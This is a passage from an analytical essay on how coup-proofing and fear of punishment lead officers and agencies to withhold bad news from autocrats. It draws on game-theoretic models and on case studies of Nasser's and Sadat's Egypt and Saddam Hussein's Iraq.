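Wanting the ruler to believe something slightly different from the truth is also enough to make reports vaguer. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an informed sender and a receiver who then acts on the message. Talk costs nothing, and nobody can check it. They prove that the sender never reveals exactly what he knows if the two want different things. He reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the ranges tend to become fewer and wider as their interests diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in one of the proofs and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

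In the standard worked example, readiness runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the officer always wants the ruler to think it somewhat higher than it is. If he wants the ruler's estimate to be 2 points too high, he can credibly send up to five different messages. If he wants it 10 points too high, he can send only two, "below 30" and "above 30". The cutoff is 30 because an officer whose readiness is exactly 30 wants the ruler to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, the ruler's best guesses after the two messages. If the officer wants the estimate 25 points too high, no message carries any information. The ruler's estimates are still correct on average, but he loses detail, as he does when he discounts reports from his brigades.

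Crawford and Sobel's result also supports an argument for appointing loyalists. If communication improves as interests converge, a ruler should learn more from a cousin who will fall with him than from an able stranger. This is plausible for news about plots at home but doubtful for news about the cousin's own brigade. The cousin also wants to keep his command, so his interests on that subject may differ from the ruler's as much as any other officer's.

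### When lies accumulate

The models so far deal with a single report, but officers report every month and have to remember what they said before. *The Dictator Dilemma* (Putkaradze 2023) models how deception grows over time. It assumes that the dictator steers his country toward a desired path using only what his advisers tell him, that the advisers' deception can never decrease, and that it changes with the difficulties the country meets.

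The simplest pair of equations that fits these assumptions takes two quantities. Let x be the real gap between the plan and the state of the country, and D the amount by which advisers understate it, so that the ruler sees a gap of x − D:

dx/dt = b − k(x − D)

dD/dt = c(x − D) while the visible gap is positive, and 0 otherwise

Troubles widen the real gap at a rate b, and the ruler narrows it at a rate of k times the gap he sees. Advisers increase their deception at a rate of c times the gap he sees, and never reduce it.

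If b = 10 a year, k = 4 and c = 1, and there is no gap or deception at the start, the gap would settle at 2.5 with honest advisers. With deception, the first six months look almost the same. After that, the gap the ruler sees holds steady at 2, while the real one grows by 2 every year and reaches about 22 after ten years. Putkaradze reports the same pattern from his own model, in which control works for some months or a year and then decays over many years. Deception rises as control declines, and the dictator believes throughout that his government is doing a reasonable though imperfect job.

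The result depends heavily on the assumption that advisers never reduce their deception. If the advisers in the example also withdrew their deception at a rate of 50 percent a year, the real gap would level off at 7.5. The assumption is reasonable because an adviser who corrects the record has to explain his earlier reports, and so risks punishment for lying as well as for candor. But it is too strong for a regime that replaces its officials often. A new commander can blame his predecessor for everything he finds, so he may report more honestly than other officers for a few weeks. Battle can also expose years of deception in a day, as it did for Nasser.

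Putkaradze matches his model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The case is apt because the regime punished officials for missing their targets, but one match is weak evidence. The series has thirteen yearly values, and a model with adjustable parameters can follow many curves of that length. Forced collectivization, the slaughter of much of the country's livestock, and droughts in the same years would each have depressed harvests even if every official had told the truth. Grain production also does not measure deception, so the model has to infer it. The official figures overstated the harvest from 1933, because Soviet statisticians estimated the crop standing in the fields, before losses in harvesting. A better test would compare what officials reported to Moscow with what they knew, district by district.

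### Private channels, spot checks and rewards

A ruler who understands his position can let junior officers write to him directly, bypassing headquarters. But an officer who goes over his commander's head risks the commander's revenge, and the ruler has to tell honest complaints from those of men who want their commander's post. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* suggests changing the last link in the chain instead. If the ruler could add one person of his choice at the top, her preferences would determine how much reaches him, because everyone below her adjusts to what she will pass on.

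Rulers who turn to sources outside the army face what Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, describe as an informational dilemma. A free press would give the ruler a good deal of information, but his subjects would get it too, and would learn how many others are discontented. Secret services keep the news private, but a ruler who relies on them is in effect sharing power with them. Many rulers set up rival agencies as a check, but this creates other problems.

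Spot checks raise p, the chance that a lie is discovered. In the first example, where the penalty for candor is 2 and the penalty for a discovered lie is 10, an officer does equally well by lying or telling the truth if the ruler inspects one brigade in five at random and the inspectors always find the truth. If the penalty for candor is 6, the ruler has to inspect three in five. Inspecting even ten brigades that claim to be ready would also tell him roughly how many of the other claims are false, which would resolve the difficulty in the table. But the inspectors are officers too, and they also weigh the penalty for candor against the risk of being caught lying. A ruler who fears a coup will also be reluctant to order the most revealing check, a surprise exercise with live ammunition.

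Private channels, and inspections that rely on questioning officers, also assume that somebody knows the truth. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models organizations in which people choose how to interpret bad signals, and finds that denial can spread from one person to another. In hierarchies, both realism and delusion spread from leaders to their subordinates. An officer who has convinced himself that his brigade is ready can satisfy an interrogator, but an inspector could still discover the problem by testing the brigade's vehicles.

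The remaining option is to reward bad news. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, work out how an employer should reward a worker who learns early that a project will probably fail. A worker who warns her should earn less than one whose project succeeds but more than one who keeps quiet and fails. If the warning does not affect how the project turns out, getting it costs the employer nothing extra. But she will usually want to act on it, for example by cancelling the project, and then nobody learns whether the project would have failed or whether the worker had been idle. This gives workers less reason to work hard. She therefore does best to promise in advance that she will let some projects run even though she expects them to lose money.

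In an army, a ruler who excuses every commander who admits to an unready brigade will therefore get more admissions and probably more unready brigades. Levitt and Snyder's remedy would be to send some of those brigades into action anyway, which does far more harm in war than in business. Too generous a reward would also tempt commanders who want more tanks or a quiet sector to exaggerate their weaknesses. The reward has to make up for what an officer loses by being candid without exceeding it by much.

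### Why a promise not to punish is hard to believe

All of these remedies except the inspections require the officer to believe that the ruler will not punish him for what he says. Levitt and Snyder open with the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who asked his staff to tell him what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job," a condition that would discourage most employees from speaking up.

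Suppose an officer who reports bad news loses 6 if the ruler breaks his promise not to punish candor, and nothing if the ruler keeps it. If the officer lies, he has a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing 10. He will tell the truth only if he thinks the ruler is at least two-thirds likely to keep the promise.

An officer has several reasons to doubt that he can safely report bad news. A report that his brigade is unready is evidence about him as its commander, since he may well be at fault, and even a fair-minded ruler will want to replace him. Armies organized to fight remove poor commanders too, but how much an officer can lose varies. Where courts and pension rules bind the government, an honest officer risks his command but keeps his freedom and income. Other officers see only that a man who brought bad news has gone, and they cannot tell whether the ruler removed him for the news,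 for the state of his brigade, or for something unrelated.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute Prendergast's claim that employers must choose between effort and honesty, showing that a well-designed "integrity contract" can secure both. If they are right, a private firm can largely solve the yes-man problem because a court will hold it to the contract. Egorov and Sonin point out that authoritarian leaders have more trouble making believable promises than democratic ones do, because they face fewer constraints on their power. A ruler's promise not to punish is therefore less believable when he is free to punish anyone.

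A ruler's concern for his reputation can partly take the place of a court in protecting honest officers. If he expects to govern for decades, he has good reason to spare them, since punishing one will silence many others. He can also publicly promote someone who brought him bad news. This restraint is hardest to keep up when he most needs accurate reports, because a ruler who fears a coup this month will give little weight to the quality of next year's reports.

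Egorov and Sonin describe another way out, from a model by the economist Roger Myerson. A leader needs his lieutenants' support, but they cannot be sure he will reward them later unless he accepts limits on his authority. He therefore accepts such limits, and they support him only as long as he observes them. The model is about payment, but the same arrangement could protect honest officers if the others would withdraw their support when the ruler punished one of them. They would have to learn what he had done, agree that it broke the rules, and act together. Coup-proofing is designed to prevent this kind of coordination, so a ruler who succeeds at it also leaves his officers unable to hold him to his promise.

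## Divided commands and rival intelligence services

Rulers who fear coups split their armed forces and security services and limit contact between the parts, because officers who cannot act together to hold a ruler to his promises also find it hard to act together against him. These divisions leave fewer people able to compare reports before they reach the ruler.

### A coup as a coordination problem

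In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He sees a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*), rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. Officers can rarely tell whether a coup in progress will work, and they may be killed if they guess wrong, so each tries to work out which side the others will join.

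Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. Seizing the main radio station helps because every garrison hears the broadcast and knows the others have heard it too. Singh also finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This makes sense if coups depend on coordination, since a general, unlike a sergeant, can summon the other commanders to a meeting.

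Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, write down the choice each potential participant faces. If joining a successful coup is worth b to him and joining a failed one costs him k, he joins when he thinks the chance of success is above

k / (b + k)

A potential participant who would lose four times as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one needs to be 80 percent sure of success before joining. In the simplest version of the model, where potential participants can judge the regime's strength almost exactly, a coup with these gains and losses succeeds only if it needs the support of no more than a fifth of them.

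Dividing the forces makes it harder for officers to be confident that a coup will succeed. A plotter has to win over commanders he has never met, whose troops answer to the ruler through a separate channel. Suppose each officer he approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting him. If he needs three commanders, he has a 73 percent chance of approaching them all without being reported. If the ruler has split the same troops among ten commanders and he needs them all, the chance falls to 35 percent. He could approach fewer and hope that the rest follow, but then his allies have less reason to believe that he will win.

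Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) tests whether counterbalancing works, using data on security forces outside the army's command in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coup attempts failed more often where rulers had such forces, but they were no rarer, and creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Officers who see a rival force forming have a reason to act before it is ready.

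The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, doubts that game theory explains much about coups without a country's history. He argues that places where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from Chile, where Pinochet's coup broke with a record of democratic transfers of power. This is compatible with Singh's account, because history shapes what officers expect one another to do. The same division of forces may therefore protect one ruler much better than another.

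### Whether good information helps plotters

If coups depend on what officers know about one another, the open exchange that gives a ruler accurate reports might also help plotters. Baker and colleagues offer a first estimate, using coup records from about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. Their model separates the benefits of a successful coup, the strength of the regime, and how precisely potential participants can judge that strength. In the model, this precision depends partly on an index of how reliable information is in each country.

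The index was higher on average in years with a successful coup (0.27) than in years with a failed one (0.21) or none (0.12), but information plays a much smaller role in the full model. Baker and colleagues simulate history with the index one standard deviation higher everywhere. The number of years with coups stays at 398, because information cannot affect whether anyone attempts a coup in the model, and the number of successes stays at about 173. The main change is that coups that attract wide support and still fail drop from three to about one, because better information keeps people from joining hopeless coups.

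Even this result is fragile. The estimated effect of information is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it loses significance when the model accounts for region or decade. It also depends on a rough measure of how many people joined each coup. Baker and colleagues treat attempts labelled conspiracies as barely supported, and all 198 of these failed. But the registry they use seems to reserve that label for plots that collapsed before anyone acted, so these attempts may have failed by definition. They say that their variables do not identify causes, and they call the simulations thought experiments. The index also describes a whole country and could miss whether officers can talk to each other, which matters most here.

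They also find that regimes with more coup-proofing are weaker when a coup comes, which seems to contradict De Bruin. They suggest this may be because the rulers in most danger have the most reason to adopt coup-proofing.

### What division does to reports

In battle, the units that most need a report are often those next to the sender. A battalion that sees enemy tanks passing its flank can warn the next battalion by radio in a minute. If the two belong to rival forces and are not allowed to contact each other directly, the warning has to go up one chain of command and down another. With three headquarters in each chain and fifteen minutes at each, the warning takes an hour and a half.

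Where the reporting chains meet only in the ruler's office, he has to notice for himself that two reports describe the same tanks. If twenty units and agencies each report to him once an hour and he spends five minutes on each report, an hour's reports take him 100 minutes to read, and he falls further behind all day. He could appoint a staff to compare the reports, but its chief would know where every unit was and have the authority to call any commander, which would make him well placed to lead a coup.

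Security services that watch for coups have fewer staff to study the enemy, because a chief who keeps his post by uncovering plots will assign his agents and analysts to his own country's officers. *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), by Sheena Greitens, compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines and argues that rulers who mainly fear coups build several competing services and recruit them from narrow groups. These services share little information and know few people outside their own circles, so they cannot identify real opponents and use violence more widely. Violence fell in Taiwan after Chiang Kai-shek unified his services in the 1950s, and it rose in the Philippines as Ferdinand Marcos fragmented his. Greitens writes about domestic repression, but agencies that keep secrets from each other should also struggle to gather good intelligence on a foreign army.

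### When rival agencies reveal the truth

The opposing argument is that agencies competing for a ruler's favour will expose each other's lies. A brigade commander who hides broken tanks has more to fear if a security service has its own men in the brigade. If he thinks the service is likely enough to report the tanks, he is safer reporting them himself.

But the chief of the service may face the same penalties. In that case, he will report the tanks only if he expects the commander to admit to them. The two men then face a coordination problem of their own, in which both may tell the truth or both may lie, and neither gains by changing alone. Fear of the ruler pushes them toward silence.

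A ruler can encourage an intelligence service to report the army's faults by rewarding it for finding them. But the agencies will settle on a common story unless they can safely disagree and turn out to be wrong. The reward also gives the service a reason to exaggerate, and the army a reason to accuse the service in return. Without enough military knowledge to judge between them, the ruler will probably believe whichever agency he already trusts, or whichever agrees with him.

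Adding intelligence agencies helps a ruler only if their sources are independent. Suppose each of five agencies hides a piece of bad news 80 percent of the time. If they decide separately, the chance that all five hide it is 33 percent. If all five rely on the same report from the brigade, and the brigade commander hides the news 80 percent of the time, the ruler misses it at least 80 percent of the time. Five matching reports then give him no more information than one. A ruler who has cut contact between agencies may take their agreement as proof even when all of them have copied the same false report.

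Dividing intelligence among rival agencies keeps them from agreeing on a story, which is the best argument for it as a way of gathering information. But it also keeps them from finding each other's mistakes. To catch those mistakes, the ruler would need a forum where the agencies could argue over the evidence in his presence.

### Leaders who choose to be badly informed

Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) argues that many leaders do not want such a place. His subject is the diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers who advise leaders in both democracies and dictatorships. He asks whether officials can get information to the leader and whether agencies can see and challenge each other's reports. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews the book and lists four types of institution. One, the "dictatorial" type, is rare,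 and Jost spends little time on it. The other three are:

| Type | How information moves | How leaders go wrong | Leaders who tend to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies advise the leader together and check each other | Less often than under the other types | Those who do not fear their officials |
| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader, but little passes between agencies | They act on reports that no other agency has checked | Those who fear their officials but also face serious threats abroad |
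| Fragmented | Officials have little part in decisions | They do not hear what officials know, and officials stop looking | Those who fear their officials and depend mainly on domestic issues |

Officials who meet regularly, share information and know the leader's plans give better advice, but they can also oppose him more effectively, by turning other elites or the public against him or by removing him. Jost argues that leaders who think their officials are able and willing to hurt them accept worse information in return for safety. This is the loyalty-information tradeoff applied to the whole government, and it can arise without the threat of a coup. In Jost's account, Lyndon Johnson feared dissent from officials who could damage his domestic programme, so he moved decisions on Vietnam out of the National Security Council and into informal lunches.

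Jost tests the argument with data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. By his count, states failed to achieve their aims in more than half of the international crises they started after the Second World War. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis and fail in it than states with siloed or fragmented ones. Mastro considers his most important result to be that institutional design predicts performance in crises better than whether a state is a democracy. Nearly two in five leaders changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. The timing suggests that they were responding to new political dangers, since the effects of a leader's personality would presumably have appeared earlier.

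Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, compares two crises in Mao Zedong's China, the Nationalist invasion scare of 1962 and the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. Mao's institutions were integrated in 1962, and he avoided serious errors. By 1969 he distrusted the party's officials and had shut them out. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops, believing it would lead Moscow to ease tensions, while some of his diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was as serious as he thought.

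Pakistan is closer to the usual pattern of coup-proofing. Its civilian leaders kept agencies apart because they feared the army, and a cabinet committee received reports that officials had rarely compared beforehand. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved the seizure of positions at Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. He expected little diplomatic reaction, though Pakistan's diplomats knew that other governments would object. Sharif had no good way to check what the army told him. Keeping the agencies apart did not protect him from a coup either, and the army overthrew him that October.

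Mastro objects that Jost treats officials' knowledge as clearer than it usually is. Officials also lack information and disagree about what it means. Leaders may also dismiss accurate advice that contradicts what they already believe, as Nasser may have done with Fawzi's report from the Syrian border. The statistics are also weakened because leaders choose their own institutions. A leader in political trouble might shut out his officials and also take bigger risks abroad. He would then fail in more crises even if his officials had nothing useful to tell him. The comparison of Mao in 1962 and 1969 only partly resolves this problem, because the Cultural Revolution changed much else in China between those years.

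### Egypt in 1967 and 1973

Jost and Brooks disagree about what a ruler needs. Brooks puts most weight on the balance of power between ruler and commanders and on how much the two sides disagree, while Jost argues that a ruler needs several civilian agencies to challenge the army, as well as control of it. Egypt is a useful test because it remained an autocracy while relations among its leaders changed.

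By the 1960s Amer had made the army his own power base. Nasser tried to take control of senior military appointments in 1962, but backed down when Amer resigned and officers rallied behind Amer. Brooks expects this division of power to be the worst arrangement, and it left neither man able to settle an argument. She reports that intelligence was politicized and that Nasser later admitted going to war with a poor estimate of how his forces would perform.

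The attack on 5 June exposed a further weakness in a command that depended on one man. According to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, which follows an account Heikal published a year after the attack, the Israelis struck between 8.30 and 9.00 in the morning, while Amer and the air force commander were flying to inspect troops in Sinai. The senior field commanders had left their units to meet them at an airfield. Egyptian troops therefore began the war without their senior field commanders or their commander-in-chief. Heikal wrote that Israeli intelligence knew about the flight.

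If the memoirs of the men at headquarters are right, Nasser did not get a figure for his remaining aircraft until that evening. What he heard earlier in the day is less certain. Until then, anyone who relied on Amer's account would have planned the defence of Sinai as if Egypt still had an air force. Nasser had no service of his own that could count the aircraft on the runways, and the man who had the figure had the most to lose by giving it to him. Heikal concluded that Egypt had known too little about an enemy that had known more than it needed to about Egypt.

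After the defeat Nasser removed Amer and purged the senior command. According to the London Review of Books, he wanted both to reform the army and to contain it as a political force, so the purge was partly coup-proofing. It probably improved his information by removing the rival who had kept bad news from him, which makes it an exception to the usual claim that coup-proofing corrupts information.

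Sadat took the process further after he became president in 1970. In 1971 he arrested a group of powerful rivals that included Fawzi, by then minister of war. In October 1972 several commanders told him that the army was not ready for the limited war he wanted, and he dismissed the new war minister, Mohammed Sadiq, soon afterwards. Sadat had heard the objections first, even if the dismissal looks like a punishment for candor, and the plan that followed accounted for Egypt's weaknesses. The army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a narrow strip on the far side, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect it from the stronger Israeli air force. Gawrych describes Sadat as well aware of the odds and seeking a political success that did not require a military victory.

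Sadat's control over the army did not protect him from mistakes. On 14 October 1973, a week into a war that was going well for Egypt, he ordered the army to advance beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles to relieve pressure on Syria. His chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, objected. The attack failed, Egypt lost about 250 tanks, and Israeli troops began crossing the canal the following night. This fits Brooks's expectation that debate suffers under a dominant ruler. Jost would add that a stronger voice from outside the army might have helped, though the reason for the attack was diplomatic.

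Israel's errors in 1973 are a reason not to blame every misjudgement on coup-proofing. Its leaders had no reason to fear a coup, and their intelligence in 1967 had been excellent. Gawrych argues that the ease of that year's victory led them to expect the Arab armies to fight just as badly the next time, and Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal caught them off guard.

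## Saddam Hussein's Iraq, 1979 to 2003

Historians know Nasser's headquarters mainly from memoirs, but for Iraq they can also read and hear what officials told Saddam Hussein at the time, because American forces captured many of the regime's files, recordings and leaders in 2003. Saddam, who had organized the Ba'ath Party's secret police, became president in July 1979 and ruled until American troops took Baghdad in April 2003. He invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and American-led armies attacked his forces in 1991 and 2003.

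### The records and the witnesses

The fullest account of how information reached Saddam is United States Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). A team under Kevin Woods spent two years on it, using dozens of interviews with Iraqi commanders and officials and thousands of captured documents. "Saddam's Delusions", in *Foreign Affairs*, is a condensed version. The Duelfer report (2004), by the CIA's special adviser on Iraqi weapons, covers the weapons programmes. *The Saddam Tapes* (2011) prints translations of his recorded meetings, and the journalist Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024) uses recordings and letters to try to explain events as Saddam saw them.

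Recordings are good evidence of what Saddam heard but not of what the speakers believed, and a captured readiness report may itself contain lies. To learn what officers had known and withheld, the team had to interview them, and many were prisoners of the army that had just defeated them. By the autumn of 2003 Saddam was in hiding and his sons were dead, so an officer risked little by blaming them. The study also relies on interrogations by other agencies, and some of the transcripts remain classified, so outsiders cannot check them.

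Some of the testimony conflicts. Saddam's personal secretary said Saddam was largely unaware of his army's weaknesses, while other officials accused the secretary of helping to deceive him. In November 2003 the director of military intelligence told one questioner that his service had been more interested in Turkey and Iran than in an American invasion, and told another that most well-informed Iraqis had privately expected the Americans to occupy the country.

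Many of the most vivid accounts of this period come from one man, Lieutenant General Raad al-Hamdani, and in most of them he is the officer who told the truth. In 2003 he commanded a corps of the Republican Guard, the better-equipped force that Saddam kept beside the regular army to protect his regime. *Saddam's War* (Woods, Murray and Holaday, 2009) draws on several days of interviews with him about the war with Iran. The project was modelled on the US Army's work with German generals after 1945. That is a reason for caution, because Franz Halder and others used the earlier project to blame Hitler for their defeats, and Hamdani himself compares Saddam's interference to Hitler's. At least one of his recollections has outside support, since his sketch of Iraq's 2002 defence plan closely matches one that coalition forces had obtained before the invasion.

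### War with Iran

Coll told the podcast Democracy Paradox that Saddam invaded Iran because he thought he could bring down Ayatollah Khomeini before Khomeini came after him. He took the turmoil in Tehran after the 1979 revolution for weakness. He also assumed that the many Arabic speakers in the region he attacked would be friendly, but they opposed him as strongly as other Iranians did. He expected to get out fairly quickly, but the war lasted eight years.

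According to United States Joint Forces Command, Saddam made the decision at a holiday resort without consulting his advisers. This fits his own description of his methods in a recording from the autumn of 1990, in which he tells his inner circle that he has forbidden his intelligence agencies to analyse American politics because that is his own speciality. He adds that he worked the same way on Iran, partly by deduction and partly through "invention and connecting the dots", without hard evidence, so he could misjudge Iran without anyone lying to him.

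His advisers also had good reason not to volunteer an opinion. At a party meeting in July 1979, aides read out the names of 66 senior members whom they accused of plotting, and guards led the accused from the hall. The Joint Forces Command study says all 66 were executed, though other accounts put the number nearer twenty. In 1982, with the war going badly, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. Guards took the minister away, and the next day his wife received his body in pieces. One of the minister's relatives, who later ran Iraq's arms industry, gave this version and said the other ministers then agreed unanimously that Saddam should stay.

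Such stories spread and grew. Coll calls it a myth that Saddam would take an offending minister out of a meeting, shoot him and come back to continue. He had only to nod at someone, and that person would disappear. Senior officers nevertheless came to believe that contradicting him meant summary execution, and they chose what to report accordingly. The brigade commander's choice described earlier likewise depends on the penalty he expects for candor. Rumour probably led officers to expect a harsher penalty than Saddam usually imposed, since several who contradicted him lost only their posts or his favour. However, these cases may understate the danger, because interviewers could question only officers who survived.

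In 1986 Iran captured the al-Fao peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip. Hamdani puts the Iraqi dead at 51,000 or more and says that Baghdad had misread Iranian strategy. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that Saddam's view of the threats he faced then changed, and with it his policies on promotion, training, command and information. He promoted able officers, expanded the Republican Guard, had it rehearse large operations, and gave commanders more freedom to plan. In April 1988 Iraqi troops retook al-Fao in about a day and a half, and they won several more battles that summer.

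This is strong evidence that Saddam's controls had been holding his army back, because the ruler and the country stayed the same while the controls changed. But other things changed too. Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale, and Iran was close to exhaustion. Coll credits the final stalemate to American help and Iran's own difficulties. Since 1982 the CIA had been giving Saddam satellite photographs of Iranian positions, a source of information that did not depend on frightened subordinates. Coll thinks Saddam still wondered whether the Americans had doctored the pictures to lead him into an ambush. The suspicion had some basis, because Washington was also secretly selling arms to Iran.

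Talmadge considers rival explanations, and her book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) adds comparisons with Iran and with the two Vietnams. One difficulty for her theory is the timing. In 1982 Iranian forces broke through near Basra, and officials in Washington feared that they would reach Baghdad. The danger was at least as great as in 1986, yet the health minister was killed for his advice that year. Perhaps Saddam needed a second disaster to convince him. But the theory then depends on what he believed about the threat, and the best evidence of that belief is the policy change the theory is meant to explain. The honesty of reports may also have improved less than the fighting did, since Hamdani describes inflated casualty figures from the battles around Basra in 1987.

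### Kuwait and the lessons of 1991

Saddam decided to invade Kuwait after consulting only his son-in-law, without involving Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff. By his own account, al-Khazraji wrote to Saddam soon afterwards that war with America was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose. When he set out the balance of forces at a meeting on 18 September 1990, Saddam angrily cut the meeting short, and later dismissed him before the fighting began. An Iraqi brigadier recalled that no senior officer dared to suggest a withdrawal before the American deadline of 15 January. Saddam had therefore received an accurate assessment four months before the war, and his treatment of al-Khazraji is probably one reason he did not get another.

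Khazraji's figures may not have surprised Saddam. In April 1990 he had told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that America had a larger air force and more rockets than Iraq, but that Arabs everywhere would fight the Americans once they saw a real war. He misjudged American willingness to fight, but he reached that conclusion himself, from accurate facts. He knew that the United States had left Vietnam after losing about 58,000 dead, and Iraq had lost almost as many on al-Fao alone. When an Iraqi aircraft hit the American warship *Stark* in 1987, he waited anxiously for a reprisal and received a diplomatic note.

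The defeat of 1991 did not change Saddam's mind. American forces had stopped before reaching Baghdad, much of the Republican Guard had escaped, and he was still in power. According to DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, a US military news item, Woods told reporters that Saddam corrected his commanders' assessments of the war and declared it a victory. The commanders adjusted their accounts to match. At one review, the head of the Republican Guard listed its achievements, including dispersing its troops so well that American Pershing nuclear missiles would have been useless. The United States had sent no Pershings to the war, and the dispersed units had been easy targets for massed armour.

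In October 1994 Saddam's younger son, Qusay, told the Guard's senior officers that his father had decided to invade Kuwait again. Their commander said it would be easy, but some division commanders warned that their troops could not yet fight the Americans. Saddam answered that he saw war as a "spiritual battle". According to Hamdani, Saddam considered jailing the most outspoken commander but in the end told him to read less. Two divisions moved to the border, tens of thousands of American soldiers arrived in Kuwait, and Saddam pulled back. Foreign governments thought their firmness had worked, but on a recording from late that year Saddam scoffs that four powers, two of them among the greatest in the world, had come to him with a memo.

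Hamdani dates the worst of the lying to a conference on 23 December 1995. He told Saddam there that the gap with America was growing and that Iraq should replace its heavy divisions with light infantry trained for guerrilla war. Saddam replied that if this were right, all the officers in the room would be dead. The other speakers, who had planned to say similar things, changed their reports. Two days later, air force officers were due to tell Saddam that a lack of parts and training would finish the air force by the end of 1996. They told him instead that its capability would increase.

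The Joint Forces Command study suggests that Saddam's anger was partly for show. He had ordered studies of how other countries had fought the Americans, and a document from the month before mentions a secret visit by the deputy chief of staff of Vietnam's army. He may have wanted to hear about guerrilla war but not to be told in front of his generals that he had lost in 1991. The officers present could not tell whether the talk of guerrilla war or of defeat had angered him, so it was safest to drop both subjects.

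### Readiness reports and secret weapons

Near the end of 2000 Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles could not move, and he told his son Qusay to deal with it. Republican Guard mechanics got the money for repairs and presented the vehicles to Qusay's inspector in two neat rows, clean and freshly painted. A second inspection required drivers to move every vehicle across the vehicle park, and none would start. Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles worked, so he ordered his staff to keep the result from him.

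This story comes from a single former official. If it is true, the check itself was sound but failed because Qusay had vouched for the repairs before he heard the result. A ruler who puts his son in charge of inspections avoids the risk that inspectors will plot against him, but the son also has a reputation to protect.

Saddam hoped that new weapons would make up for equipment that United Nations sanctions kept him from replacing. The Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the state arms industry, listed more than 170 research projects in its report for 2002–2003. One senior official said that its leaders promised Saddam weapons they knew Iraq could not build, and faked plans and designs when he asked about progress. The commission's chief also blamed outsiders. Saddam's generous rewards did as much harm in the arms industry as punishment did in the army, because he gave inventors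 money and cars on flimsy evidence, which tempted badly paid professors to exaggerate their results. In late 2002 he ordered the commission to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American satellites with a virus.

Saddam himself misled others about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had used poison gas on Kurdish civilians in 1987, said Saddam told his senior colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons. Saddam refused to remove all doubt, because Israel might then attack. Months after the war, several senior officials still thought another branch of the regime might have a hidden stock, one of them partly because of the CIA's public confidence. When Saddam decided in late 2002 to satisfy the UN inspectors, the Republican Guard ordered the words "nerve agents" removed from radio instructions. American eavesdroppers took a message of this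 kind as evidence of concealment, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented it that way on 5 February 2003. Duelfer's team concluded that Saddam was keeping the weapons programmes ready for the end of sanctions, so he may still have meant to revive them.

In December 2002 some Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about their units. By Hamdani's account, Saddam's personal secretary met them on the way in and told them they must make him happy, and they then lied to Saddam.

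### Limits on contact and the plan of December 2002

After the Shia and Kurdish uprisings of 1991, Saddam told his forces to protect the regime first, prepare for regional enemies second, and defend against an American-led attack last. He stationed them accordingly, with the regular army farthest from Baghdad and the Republican Guard closer in. Only the smaller Special Republican Guard could enter the city, and he did not let the army have maps of it.

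Barzan Abd al-Ghafur, Saddam's cousin and the commander of the Special Republican Guard, said that he had no dealings with any other force. A colleague thought he got the post because he was too dull to threaten the regime and too timid to join a plot. One corps commander sent out scouts to find the friendly units beside him because he was not allowed to ask them where they were. Hamdani invited every informer to his staff meetings, including those he was not supposed to know about, so that none would report a secret gathering.

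The commander of the Al-Nida armoured division had more freedom. He trained his troops largely as he chose and contacted other division commanders directly during the war. He told interviewers this was because he came from Tikrit, Saddam's home town, and the others did not. His division was also the best equipped in the army, but air attacks and desertion reduced it from 13,000 men to fewer than 1,000 without a ground battle. His freedom to communicate did not prevent these losses, but this is a limited test of its value because most of the commanders he might have contacted still had reason to fear talking to him.

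On 18 December 2002 the Republican Guard's chief of staff showed his commanders a map of Baghdad with four coloured rings around it. Units would hold an outer ring until Saddam gave the order, then withdraw together to the next, and finally fight to the death in the innermost. The plan did not account for rivers and bridges, and it required close coordination between units whose commanders were afraid to speak to each other. Hamdani objected that the army could not fight like this, and Qusay told him that Saddam had already signed the plan. According to al-Majid, planners met five more times before the war without settling anything.

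Hamdani calls the plan for concentric rings of defence stupid and presents it as a surprise. Another general said that Iraq's staff college routinely taught concentric rings, an idea it had taken from Sandhurst, the British military academy. In a 1995 recording, one of Saddam's deputies also proposes basing the defence on the cities. Saddam may therefore have chosen a textbook idea, and his worse mistake was to sign the plan before those who would have to carry it out could raise the problem of the rivers.

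### Reports from the front in 2003

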